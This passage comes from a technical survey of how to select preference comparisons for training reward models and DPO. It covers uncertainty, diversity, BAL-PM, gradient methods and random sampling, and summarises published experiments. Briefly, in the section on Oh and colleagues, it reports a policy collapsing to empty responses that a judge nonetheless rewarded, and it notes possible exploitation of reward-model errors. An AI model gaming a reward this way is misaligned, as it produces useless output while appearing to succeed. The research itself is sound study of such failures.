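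The variance rule should have avoided this problem, so they examined the ensemble's estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as an artificial annotator. Because they knew its exact probability of choosing each summary, they could measure the error in the ensemble's predictions. If disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty, the members should disagree most where the ensemble's predictions are worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

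Gleave and Irving blame the ensemble members' shared starting point. All were copies of one pretrained model and changed little during fine-tuning, so they tended to make the same mistakes. If so, closeness to a good pretrained model would help a reward model learn from few labels but also make its ensemble poor at estimating uncertainty. They suggest that developers might need several separately pretrained models, or ensembles with thousands of members. In an earlier study of simulated robotics and Atari games, where networks learned from scratch, a similar ensemble saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

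The experiment also gave any selection rule little room to improve on random sampling. Even with all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with annotators on only 62% of test comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Summarization is a narrow task, as Gleave and Irving point out, and random sampling may be harder to beat there than in open-ended dialogue. Gleave and Irving also ignored redundancy when choosing comparisons.

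### Prompts with unpredictable responses

BALD and entropy sampling both need a pair of responses for each prompt before they can score it. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a rule that ranks the prompts themselves. It uses the entropy of the language model's responses, which they estimate by sampling $N$ responses to a prompt and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

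$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log \pi(y_n\mid x)$$

The score is high if the model spreads its probability over many different responses, which is different from being unsure which response people would prefer. A request for a poem has many plausible answers, so its entropy is high even if the reward model can rank poems perfectly. The formula also adds the log-probabilities of every word in a response, so prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher.

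Muldrew and colleagues combined this with a rule they call preference certainty, which selects the response pairs with the largest predicted reward difference, the reverse of entropy sampling. They reasoned that many confident predictions are wrong early in training, and that DPO makes its largest updates on those pairs.

They trained two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to continue film reviews positively and the other to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels in batches of 128 and judged the results. The table shows win rates in percent over nine runs, against the untrained model's continuations for reviews and human-written summaries for Reddit posts. Standard errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

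| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Across all eight combinations of task and budget tested, entropy beat random sampling by an average of 0.6 points and certainty beat it by 2.6. Combining the two rules brought no consistent benefit. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using certainty alone, which means not using entropy, their method of choosing prompts.

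*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) later tested the entropy rule on mathematics and physics problems with two newer models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers, labelled 300 pairs per round. After four rounds, entropy selection gave higher test accuracy than random selection in five of six settings. The gains were small, with four below two points and the largest at 3.7. Entropy may be a more sensible signal for such problems, because each has one right answer and varied responses suggest that the model hasn't found it. Like those of Muldrew and colleagues, these results are for language models trained with DPO.

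### Prompts with large differences between responses

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, also rank prompts, but by how strongly an existing reward model distinguishes between the responses to them. They sample $n$ responses to a prompt and use the reward model to compute $p_{ij}$, the predicted probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. Every pair counts in both orders, so the average is always 0.5. The preference variance is

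$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\Big(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

The variance is zero if all the responses are equally good and close to 0.25 if the reward model is almost certain about every pair. One of their low-variance prompts is "Are you an AI assistant?", to which all the answers are much the same. They contrast it with a question about how to hack a computer, which may lead to anything from a refusal to full instructions.

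They argue that prompts with low preference variance can't change the language model much. If $p_{ij}$ is near 0.5, updates in favour of either response are about equally likely, so they nearly cancel on average. To bound the average DPO update, they split the pairs at a threshold $c$. Pairs with a probability within $c$ of 0.5 contribute an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up at most a fraction $V/c^2$ of the total, where $V$ is the preference variance. Choosing the best $c$ shows that the size of the average update is at most a constant times $V^{1/3}$. This is only an upper limit, so it justifies dropping prompts with a variance near zero but doesn't prove that high-variance prompts are useful. The limit is also loose, since reducing the variance a thousandfold lowers it only tenfold.

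Guo and colleagues tested the rule with two language models and two sets of prompts. They trained each model on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. On AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for answer length, training on the highest-variance half beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. It also beat training on prompts selected for the largest reward gap between any two responses, even when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters.

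On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts, training on the tenth with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. They also didn't test a random tenth, which might have done nearly as well if the full dataset contains far more labels than the model needs.

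Preference variance is almost the opposite of uncertainty. Because $p(1-p)=\tfrac14-(p-\tfrac12)^2$, the average of $p(1-p)$ over a prompt's pairs is exactly 0.25 minus its preference variance. A prompt with the highest possible variance therefore has the lowest possible average of $p(1-p)$, the factor that makes a verdict informative in D-optimal design. Each rule may still be right for its own purpose. DPO benefits from pairs with a clear winner, and in the experiments with halves the same reward model calculated the variance and supplied the labels, whereas a developer training a reward model is paying for verdicts that an existing one can't predict. Even within DPO the evidence conflicts, since *AIR* improved its results by keeping prompts on which different models' answers received similar scores.

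### BAL-PM: uncertainty plus an entropy term

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for the disappointing results of uncertainty-based selection in this field. They argue that BALD picks redundant comparisons, so their method, BAL-PM, also favors variety among the prompts. Their study is the most direct test of combining uncertainty with diversity because it trains reward models and uses human labels.

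The pool consists of prompts with two responses each. BAL-PM works as follows:

1. Run every prompt, with and without its responses, through a frozen language model and store the resulting vectors.
2. Train an ensemble of small networks, called adapters, on the stored vectors of the comparisons labelled so far.
3. Use the ensemble to calculate the expected information gain $U$ for every unlabelled comparison.
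4. Choose the comparison with the highest sum of information gain and prompt entropy.
5. Add its prompt to the set of chosen prompts, recalculate the entropy term, and choose again until the batch is full.
6. Buy the labels, retrain the adapters and return to step 3.

If $X$ is the set of prompts chosen so far, the score in step 4 is

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\hat H\big(X\cup\{x\}\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ controls the balance between the two terms. $\hat H$ estimates the entropy of the chosen prompts' embeddings, which measures how widely they are spread. This is a third sense of entropy, separate from uncertainty about a verdict and the variety of a language model's responses.

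Estimating entropy normally requires a probability density, which is very hard to fit in thousands of dimensions. BAL-PM uses distances between neighbours instead. Suppose there are $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius has volume $c_d\,\varepsilon_i^d$, where $c_d$ is a constant, and contains about $k$ of the $N$ points. The density there is therefore about $k/(N c_d\,\varepsilon_i^d)$. Entropy is the average of minus the log-density, which gives

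$$\hat H\approx\log\frac{N}{k}+\log c_d+\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^N\log\varepsilon_i$$

The estimate rises when points are far from their neighbours, so the term favours prompts from sparse regions. It is closer to the mean-distance version of coverage than k-center is, because it averages over all points, while k-center depends on the worst one. The logarithm limits how much a single remote prompt can add, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the term can still favour nonsensical prompts.

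With only a few labelled prompts, the distances between them would give a poor estimate, so BAL-PM also uses the unlabelled pool. It finds the distance from a candidate to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, then counts the chosen prompts within that distance. A candidate scores well if it is in a sparse region and has few chosen neighbours.

Step 5 prevents a batch of near-copies. The information gain can't change until new labels arrive, but the entropy term can change as the batch fills. Once one rewording of the tax question is in the batch, the others score lower, and a comparison about something else can score higher than them even if the ensemble is slightly less uncertain about it.

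Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the same Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving and measured the probability that the reward model gave to held-out human verdicts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to do equally well on these summaries, and 68% fewer on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The reward models were trained on Reddit posts, so the second figure measures how well they generalized to a different kind of text. BAL-PM also outperformed earlier Bayesian methods that reduce redundancy by choosing comparisons at random, with a higher probability for those with higher BALD scores.

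The gains were similar when the frozen language model had 70 billion or 140 billion parameters. Experiments at that size were feasible because the large model processes each text only once, and all later training involves the small adapters. When Melo and colleagues removed either the uncertainty term or the entropy term, the results got worse, so neither accounts for the whole gain.

Gleave and Irving's explanation doesn't fit these results well. BAL-PM's adapters share one frozen language model, so they should be at least as alike as the fully fine-tuned members of the earlier ensemble. If similarity between members had been the only problem, it should have hurt BAL-PM too. Redundancy probably explains part of the earlier failure, but the studies also differ in language model size, measure of success and how they drew candidates, so comparing them can't show how large that part is.

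### How much comes from not repeating prompts?

The training pool has about 93,000 comparisons but only some 14,000 distinct prompts, because annotators compared an average of between six and seven pairs of summaries for each Reddit post. A rule that scores comparisons by uncertainty may therefore choose the same post repeatedly, since whatever makes one pair of summaries hard to judge often affects the others. BAL-PM's entropy term discourages this repetition. Some of its advantage might then come from not labelling the same prompt twice, which needs no ensemble or entropy estimate.

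If every prompt had the same number of comparisons, 5,000 random draws would reach about 4,300 different prompts, so 14% of the labels would go to a prompt that already had one. Avoiding those repeats would save only 14% of the labels, even if the repeats added nothing to training. Random sampling would need about 13,500 draws before a third were repeats. The actual number of comparisons varies by prompt, which makes repeats more common than this, but at budgets of a few thousand labels, avoiding them still seems unlikely to explain the whole 33% saving, let alone the 68%.

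Avoiding repeated prompts could explain much more of BAL-PM's advantage over plain BALD than of its advantage over random sampling, because BALD concentrates on a few prompts and random sampling doesn't. The cleanest control would be random sampling with a limit of one comparison per prompt. The closest existing run is the one without the uncertainty term, which chooses prompts only for their spread. That run also favours isolated prompts, so it tests more than the effect of avoiding repeats.

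A developer with millions of user prompts and one pair of responses for each would have few exact repeats. BAL-PM could then help only by avoiding near-copies and finding comparisons on which the ensemble disagrees, so it might save considerably fewer labels.

### Combining the two aims through gradients

BADGE, which Jordan Ash and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020, needs neither an ensemble nor a weight like $\beta$. It represents each item by the update that training on it would make to the model's last layer. The true label is unknown, so BADGE assumes that the model's own prediction is correct. For a preference comparison with feature difference $z$, the length of this update would be

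$$\min(p,\,1-p)\,\lVert z\rVert$$

An uncertain comparison therefore has a long vector and a predictable one has a short vector, while the direction depends on how the two responses differ. BADGE then picks items one at a time, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest item already chosen. Predictable comparisons all lie near the origin and so close to each other, which means BADGE rarely picks more than a few. Long vectors that point in different directions are far apart, so it tends to pick comparisons that are both uncertain and different from each other. However, BADGE still measures uncertainty by closeness to 50%, which doesn't distinguish noise in the labels from gaps in what the model has learned.

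*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects comparisons for robot reinforcement learning by combining an estimate of epistemic uncertainty with a filter that clusters the candidates to keep them varied. It also selects for relevance to the behaviour of the robot's current policy. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, DUO could outperform leading methods with the same number of comparisons, and it was robust to a simulated teacher that sometimes answered irrationally. The overall result doesn't show how much the diversity filter contributed.

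Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, use gradients to choose labels for DPO. For each prompt with two responses, they calculate how the difference in reward would change with the language model's weights. Call this gradient $g$. Their rule picks the candidate with the largest value of

$$g^\top V^{-1}g$$

where $V$ adds up the matrices $gg^\top$ of everything chosen so far. The value is large if $g$ points in a direction that earlier choices have neglected. Adding the candidate to $V$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by one plus this value, so ActiveDPO is a greedy form of D-optimal design that uses gradients as features and leaves out $p(1-p)$. Like BAL-PM, it updates after every choice within a batch, without waiting for the labels.

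A full gradient has as many entries as the language model has weights. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress them at random to 8,192 dimensions. Results were worse with fewer dimensions and no better with more. They also scale every gradient to length 1 so that response length doesn't influence the choice. Scaling improved results clearly on long-form question answering but only marginally on Reddit summaries, where responses vary less in length.

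In each round, Lin and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, giving 3,000 candidate pairs, and labelled 50 of the pairs. ActiveDPO produced higher average rewards than random selection with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. It also beat the method of Muldrew and colleagues, which did worse than random selection on the 7-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs with large predicted differences in reward helps while many of the predictions are wrong, but stops helping as the predictions improve. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the final responses, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors.

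In another experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different data, then trained each copy separately on three sets of preference labels. The set that gave the best result for one copy gave the worst for the other. The value of a label evidently depended on what the model had already learned, which k-center can't take into account because it uses only fixed distances between prompts.

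That advantage may shrink as models improve. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike with larger models. Oh and colleagues tested an entropy-based rule on modern models and found little or no benefit over random sampling.

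## The case for random sampling

Most of the experiments so far use random sampling as a baseline, but some researchers argue that developers should simply use it to choose their prompts. A random sample has roughly the same mix of prompts as the pool, and drawing one takes almost no compute.

### An unbiased estimate of the loss

Training lowers the average loss on the labelled comparisons, but the developer wants a low average over the whole pool. Suppose the $M$ labelled comparisons are a uniform draw from a pool of $N$, and write $\ell_i$ for the loss of some fixed reward model on comparison $i$. Every comparison has the same chance of entering the sample, so

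$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_{i_m}\Big]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average loss over 1,000 randomly chosen labels has a standard error of about 0.016, however large the pool is.

A selective rule lacks this property. In the toy pool of 60 everyday questions, 39 coding questions and one odd prompt, suppose the loss is 0.3 on each everyday question, 0.5 on each coding question and 2 on the odd prompt. The pool's average loss is 0.395. If K-center can label two prompts, it may choose an everyday question and the odd prompt, whose average loss is 1.15. Training on those labels would give the odd prompt half the weight, although it is only one of the pool's 100 prompts.

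Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to remove the bias by giving less weight to items that the rule was more likely to select. If $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked its $m$-th item from those still unlabelled, the weight on that item's loss is

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Under random sampling, every item has a weight of 1. In a large pool, an item that another method is twice as likely to pick as random sampling gets a weight of about one half.

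The correction works only if every unlabelled item has some chance of being selected. K-center, the greedy DPP algorithm and picking the most uncertain items all give most of the pool no chance, and if the batch leaves out coding questions, no weighting can make up for them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be drawn, or following the selection rule most of the time and drawing uniformly at random otherwise.

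Mixing a selection rule with occasional uniform draws can waste most of the labels the rule selects. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 prompts, following the rule for 90% of picks and drawing uniformly for the rest. Correcting for the uneven selection gives the first label a weight of 0.1 if the rule picked it and 9.1 if it came from a uniform draw. The 10% of labels drawn uniformly would then carry over 90% of the total weight.

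### When the bias does no harm

A sampling rule can estimate the pool's loss more precisely than random sampling if each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the chances were exactly proportional, the weighted average would equal the pool's loss, even with a single label. Nobody can set these exact probabilities in practice because the losses depend on the missing labels.

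But a more precise estimate doesn't necessarily produce a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines to curved data, the weights helped a lot, because without them a few unusual points pulled the line away from the rest. When they trained neural networks to classify images, the weights removed the bias but left the networks no better, and often slightly worse. A flexible network fits its training data too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Selecting hard examples raises the training loss, which partly offsets this difference.

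The argument that random sampling avoids bias is stronger for a linear reward model on fixed embeddings than for a large, fully fine-tuned network. Even for a linear model, the bias from selecting comparisons matters only if the model is wrong. If the true reward is linear in the features, each verdict follows the same logistic formula whichever comparisons the developer picks, so D-optimal design needs no weights to correct for the selection. Random sampling offers some protection when the formula is only approximately right.

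The argument applies fully to test sets, because the reward model hasn't been fitted to them. A developer who uses a rule to choose which prompts to label for training should still test the reward model on a random or weighted sample.

Labels for randomly chosen prompts are also easier to reuse, since the choice doesn't depend on what one model found difficult. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the labels that worked best for one copy of a language model worked worst for another. Weighting can help with reuse too. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes a weighted sample that gives unbiased loss estimates even for a different type of model.

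### Nothing to set up

Random sampling needs only a list of prompts and a random number generator. A selection rule may also need an embedding, a distance measure, a batch size and a setting that balances diversity against uncertainty. The developer can't easily find out which choices work best, because comparing two rules on a new pool means buying labels for both, when the rules are meant to save labels. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) call this the validation paradox in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*. The developer therefore has to rely on results from other datasets.

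Those results can be fragile. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) tried more than 4.6 million combinations of settings on 92 tabular datasets and found that the software implementation of a rule could affect the results more than the choice of rule. The results from two implementations of one rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 0.45. According to two surveys they cite, people who work with language data avoid active learning mainly because it is complicated to set up and they don't trust it to work.

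### How often random sampling misses rare prompts

A large random sample is already varied. If a pool divides evenly into 100 topics, 1,000 randomly chosen prompts have a 99.6% chance of including every topic.

Real pools are less even. If a region holds a share $p$ of the prompts, the chance that $n$ random labels all miss it is $(1-p)^n$ in a large pool. A 95% chance of at least one label from the region therefore requires

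$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\approx\frac3p$$

A developer sampling at random needs 299 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one prompt from a region with 1% of the prompts, and 2,995 for a region with 0.1%. A single label is unreliable because annotators disagree. The developer would need 10,000 labels in total to expect ten from the smaller region.

Random sampling can also miss many regions if the pool contains many rare ones. Suppose a tenth of the pool consists of 100 regions, each containing 0.1% of the pool's prompts. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss about 37 of these regions, and a sample of 2,995 would miss about five.

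Supporters of random sampling can reply that these gaps have little effect on average accuracy. If the reward model guesses on every comparison in a region with 0.1% of the prompts, its overall accuracy is at most 0.05 percentage points lower than if it got them all right. Random sampling selects prompts from each region roughly in proportion to its size, which is sensible if mistakes are equally serious everywhere. It is harder to defend if the rare prompts are requests for help with a weapon or messages from someone in danger.

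### Noisy labels limit the possible savings

The best-known theoretical argument for active learning assumes error-free labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard example, in which points lie on a line and every point beyond an unknown threshold belongs to one class. Random sampling needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, while binary search needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error rate of 1%, random sampling needs roughly 100 labels and binary search roughly seven.

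One wrong label can send a simple binary search into the wrong half of the line. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that, for noisy labels, earlier guarantees offered at best a constant-factor improvement over random sampling. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that the best possible active method always improves on random sampling in the leading term of the number of labels needed. The ratio of this term to the corresponding term for random sampling is proportional to the error rate of the best available model, so the saving shrinks as labels get noisier.

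Label noise matters for preference data. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, even a reward model trained on all 92,858 labels disagreed with 38% of the test labels. Hanneke's theorem shows that selection can sometimes help when labels are noisy, but it concerns an optimal algorithm, so it doesn't show that k-center, a DPP or any other common rule beats random sampling.

### Random sampling with modern language models

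Oh and colleagues provide some of the strongest recent evidence for random sampling. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model generates new responses to compare during training. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. The labels came from GPT-5 models and from reward models, including the weak DeBERTa, the strong Skywork-Reward-V2, and Beaver, which specializes in safety.

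Oh and colleagues compared an active selection rule with choosing response pairs at random. The active rule kept the prompts with the highest response entropy, then the response pairs with the largest reward margin. They gave both methods the same number of labels and training steps, and ran each setting with three random seeds.

They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and how much accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of their 27 combinations of data, judge and model, including all six with GPT-5 judges. The table shows the range of outcomes, with win rates in percent and benchmark changes in percentage points.

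| Data, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmless, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 (1.7B) | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmless, Skywork, Qwen3 (1.7B) | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmless, Beaver, Gemma (2B) | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

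The Gemma result is the strongest evidence for the active rule, because random sampling sometimes made the model collapse. In one example with this model and judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the win rate was above 70%, apparently because the judge rewarded empty responses.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection can prevent such collapses in fragile settings. On the harmless data, average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in three settings with random sampling and in none with the active rule. On UltraFeedback, it fell by that much in three settings with each method. The average for Gemma and Beaver has a standard deviation of 15.9 points across three runs, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. Active selection may help prevent collapses, but three runs per setting are too few to be confident that it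 does.

The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random sampling. This is a serious drawback when a model supplies cheap labels, but it matters much less with human annotators. Even if each cycle collected only one label, the extra three minutes on one processor would be less than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allow for a human comparison.

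Oh and colleagues think random sampling does well because pretrained models need little steering and comparisons between their own responses are already informative. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly. They also tested only one active rule, which was not designed to spread labels across different prompts. Muldrew and colleagues had tested the same rule earlier and recommended dropping its entropy step. Oh and colleagues also evaluated language models trained with DPO, so a rule that failed in their experiments could still produce a better separate reward model.

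### Gains that vanish with better training

In image classification, a weak random-sampling baseline can easily make selection rules look useful. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) compared random sampling with several uncertainty and diversity rules, including greedy k-center, in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*. They found that published accuracies for random sampling differed by as much as 13 percentage points between papers with the same settings.

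With a random 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled, a network reached 68% accuracy in Sener and Savarese's k-center paper. Munjal and colleagues reached 77% with random sampling, and 86% after adding regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They randomly distorted the training images and averaged the network's weights from different points in training. With this regularization, no selection rule they tested beat random sampling on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, k-center beat random sampling by less than half a percentage point with a quarter of the images labelled, but they ran that experiment only once.

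Lüth and colleagues also found that tuning could matter more than selection. With 200 labels, their tuned networks matched the accuracy that an earlier study reached with 1,000. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their tuned networks trained on randomly chosen examples beat the published results of several recent selection methods.

But Lüth and colleagues also found that selection generally helped when some classes were much rarer than others. This seems to contradict Munjal and colleagues, who saw no advantage in their test of imbalanced classes. The results may differ because Munjal and colleagues describe making only the starting labels imbalanced, while Lüth and colleagues used imbalanced pools. Lüth and colleagues also gave every class equal weight in the final score, so labels from rare classes affected the score more than their share of the pool would suggest.

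BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity, always matched or beat random sampling in their tests, while entropy sampling, BALD and k-center each did worse than random sampling in some settings. Selection helped less when the networks had been pretrained on unlabelled images. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so selection may help them less too.

Uncertainty sampling can also do worse than random sampling when there are many features. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) tested a rule that chooses the points closest to the boundary between classes for labeling. With moderate regularization, models trained on these points were less accurate than models trained on random samples, over broad ranges of label counts. Strong regularization closed the gap but made the predictions worse.

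### Random selection of text

Text results are more mixed. *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025) compared random sampling with choosing representative texts. At the smallest budget on one dataset, the language model FLAN-T5 scored 87 with representative texts and 72 with random ones. At the next budget, random sampling was slightly ahead, 87 to 86. Another model, BART, scored only 61 with representative texts at the smallest budget, compared with 75 with random ones.

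In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) suggest that random sampling works well because it preserves the full dataset's mix of examples. They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on subsets of three question-answering datasets. Five selection rules that favour difficult examples often failed to beat random selection. They then grouped the examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always matched most closely. Across methods and budgets, a poorer match went with lower accuracy (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90).

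They then tested a coverage rule that groups the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then picks one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, it did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a training mixture that covers many subjects, it scored higher than random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, its lead ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points. On a programming test, it trailed by almost five points with 5% of the data but led by almost three with 25%.

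These results suggest that coverage can help when a pool is so varied that a modest random sample leaves noticeable gaps. The coverage rule is closer to random sampling than k-center is, because it picks a random example from each cluster instead of the most distant examples. However, all the examples already had written answers, so the study doesn't show how many preference labels the rule would save.

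### The evidence for selection on reward models

Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers or DPO, and some of the most direct tests on reward models favour selection. Melo and colleagues report that BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels, and Shen and colleagues trained better reward models with D-optimal design. Better training might shrink these gains too. Repeating the experiments with carefully regularized reward models would show whether random sampling catches up.

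Whether active selection beats random sampling also depends on how the reward model estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two using each of five estimation methods. Active selection was clearly better with three of them, including an ensemble. It did not beat random selection with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off parts of the network at random, and it tied with random selection with the paper's own method.

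The other argument for selection is that random sampling finds few rare cases. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) studied tasks in which a model classifies pairs of texts and nearly all pairs are obvious negatives. Uncertainty sampling let the developer skip most of these and label pairs near the model's decision boundary. But choosing the most uncertain pair from a small random subset worked poorly, because the subset was unlikely to contain any uncertain pairs.

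The same problem could affect preference experiments that narrow the pool at random before applying a rule. Gleave and Irving, for instance, chose each comparison from 16 random candidates. If a type of comparison makes up 0.1% of the pool, only about 1.6% of these groups contain one, so even a rule that always picked it could give it no more than that share of the labels. This is about 16 times its share under random sampling, but a rule that searched the whole pool could select many more.

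## Outliers: wasted labels or missing cases

Random sampling is as likely to pick an odd prompt as any other, while most rules that spread labels across a pool pick it early. In the toy pool, labelling the odd prompt C wastes money if C is garbage, but if C is a rare and sensible request, it may be the only example the reward model gets of such requests.

### Why diversity rules pick odd prompts

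K-center has to cover even the most isolated prompt. Linear-kernel DPPs and D-optimal design on raw vectors favour prompts with long vectors, even when those vectors point in ordinary directions. Uncertainty rules can also select odd prompts, because nobody can predict which of two answers to a meaningless question an annotator will prefer.

BAL-PM, which adds an entropy term to its uncertainty score, favours prompts in sparse regions. Melo and colleagues warn that it may give high scores to nonsensical prompts. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for seeing new things may keep watching random static because every frame is new. How much this matters depends on the embedding. If the language model maps all nonsense to one small region, a few labels there lower the scores of the rest. If it scatters nonsense across the space, each garbled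 prompt looks new. Melo and colleagues expect better language models to reduce the problem, but they tested BAL-PM on Reddit posts, which give little idea of how it would handle raw user traffic.

### What counts as odd

A pool of real prompts contains several kinds of oddity, and they don't all lie far from other prompts:

- **Garbled text**, such as half a sentence or a file in the wrong encoding. A label teaches the reward model little except how to treat garbled text.
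- **Template text**, such as a form that a script submits thousands of times with a different serial number. The copies lie close together, so k-center needs only one label for them, while random sampling labels them in proportion to their number.
- **Prompts that annotators can't judge**, such as a request to fix a file that the user forgot to attach. These can sit right among ordinary coding questions.
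- **Rare languages and subjects**, which are isolated because few users write about them. An annotator with the right knowledge can label them as reliably as anything else.
- **Rare but dangerous requests.** A question about poisoning someone may lie close to ordinary questions about medicines, so a rule based on distance could miss it.

A prompt's distance from other prompts is a poor guide to whether it is worth labelling. K-center may select scattered junk prompts and still miss a dangerous request that lies close to harmless ones.

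### Questions that models fail to learn

The best-known evidence that active learning wastes labels on outliers comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection strategies with five models on four datasets. The two main pools had 400,000 and 900,000 questions, and two small ones covered only sports and food. The strategies included uncertainty rules, BALD and three versions of k-center, which measured distances between questions, images or combined representations of both. Each run started with 5% to 50% of the pool labeled and added another 10% per round.

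No strategy consistently beat random sampling, and some did worse. To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. They read a random sample of 100 of these questions, and all fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the image, outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and others had several reasonable answers.

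Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups "collective outliers". Unlike prompt C, a question in such a group can have many close neighbours. The active strategies selected many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only as these ran low. Uncertainty rules picked them because the model's confidence stayed low. K-center picked them because they looked different from the labelled questions. Karamcheti and colleagues argue that they continued to look different after labelling because the network never learned to represent them well. A fixed embedding might avoid this problem, since new labels don't change its distances.

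They then removed the questions with the lowest product of confidence and variability in confidence. When they removed half the pool, active strategies were up to two to three times as label-efficient as random sampling. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%.

This is good evidence that the hard questions were a large part of the problem, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. They made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the questions removed in the most successful run were of other kinds. Many may have been easy, because a question that the model answers correctly from the start also has low variability. The filter also required the answer to every question in the pool, so it couldn't have saved any labels. Karamcheti and colleagues present it only as a tool for analysis.

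*Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (Snijders, Kiela and Margatina, 2023) found a similar pattern in text. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pool combined 60,000 examples from three datasets, and each strategy ended up with 4,000 labels. The table shows accuracy in percent on a fourth dataset that was not in the pool.

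| Selection | Full pool | Hard examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Entropy, averaged over dropout | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| BALD | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| Diversity | 76.6 | 74.6 |

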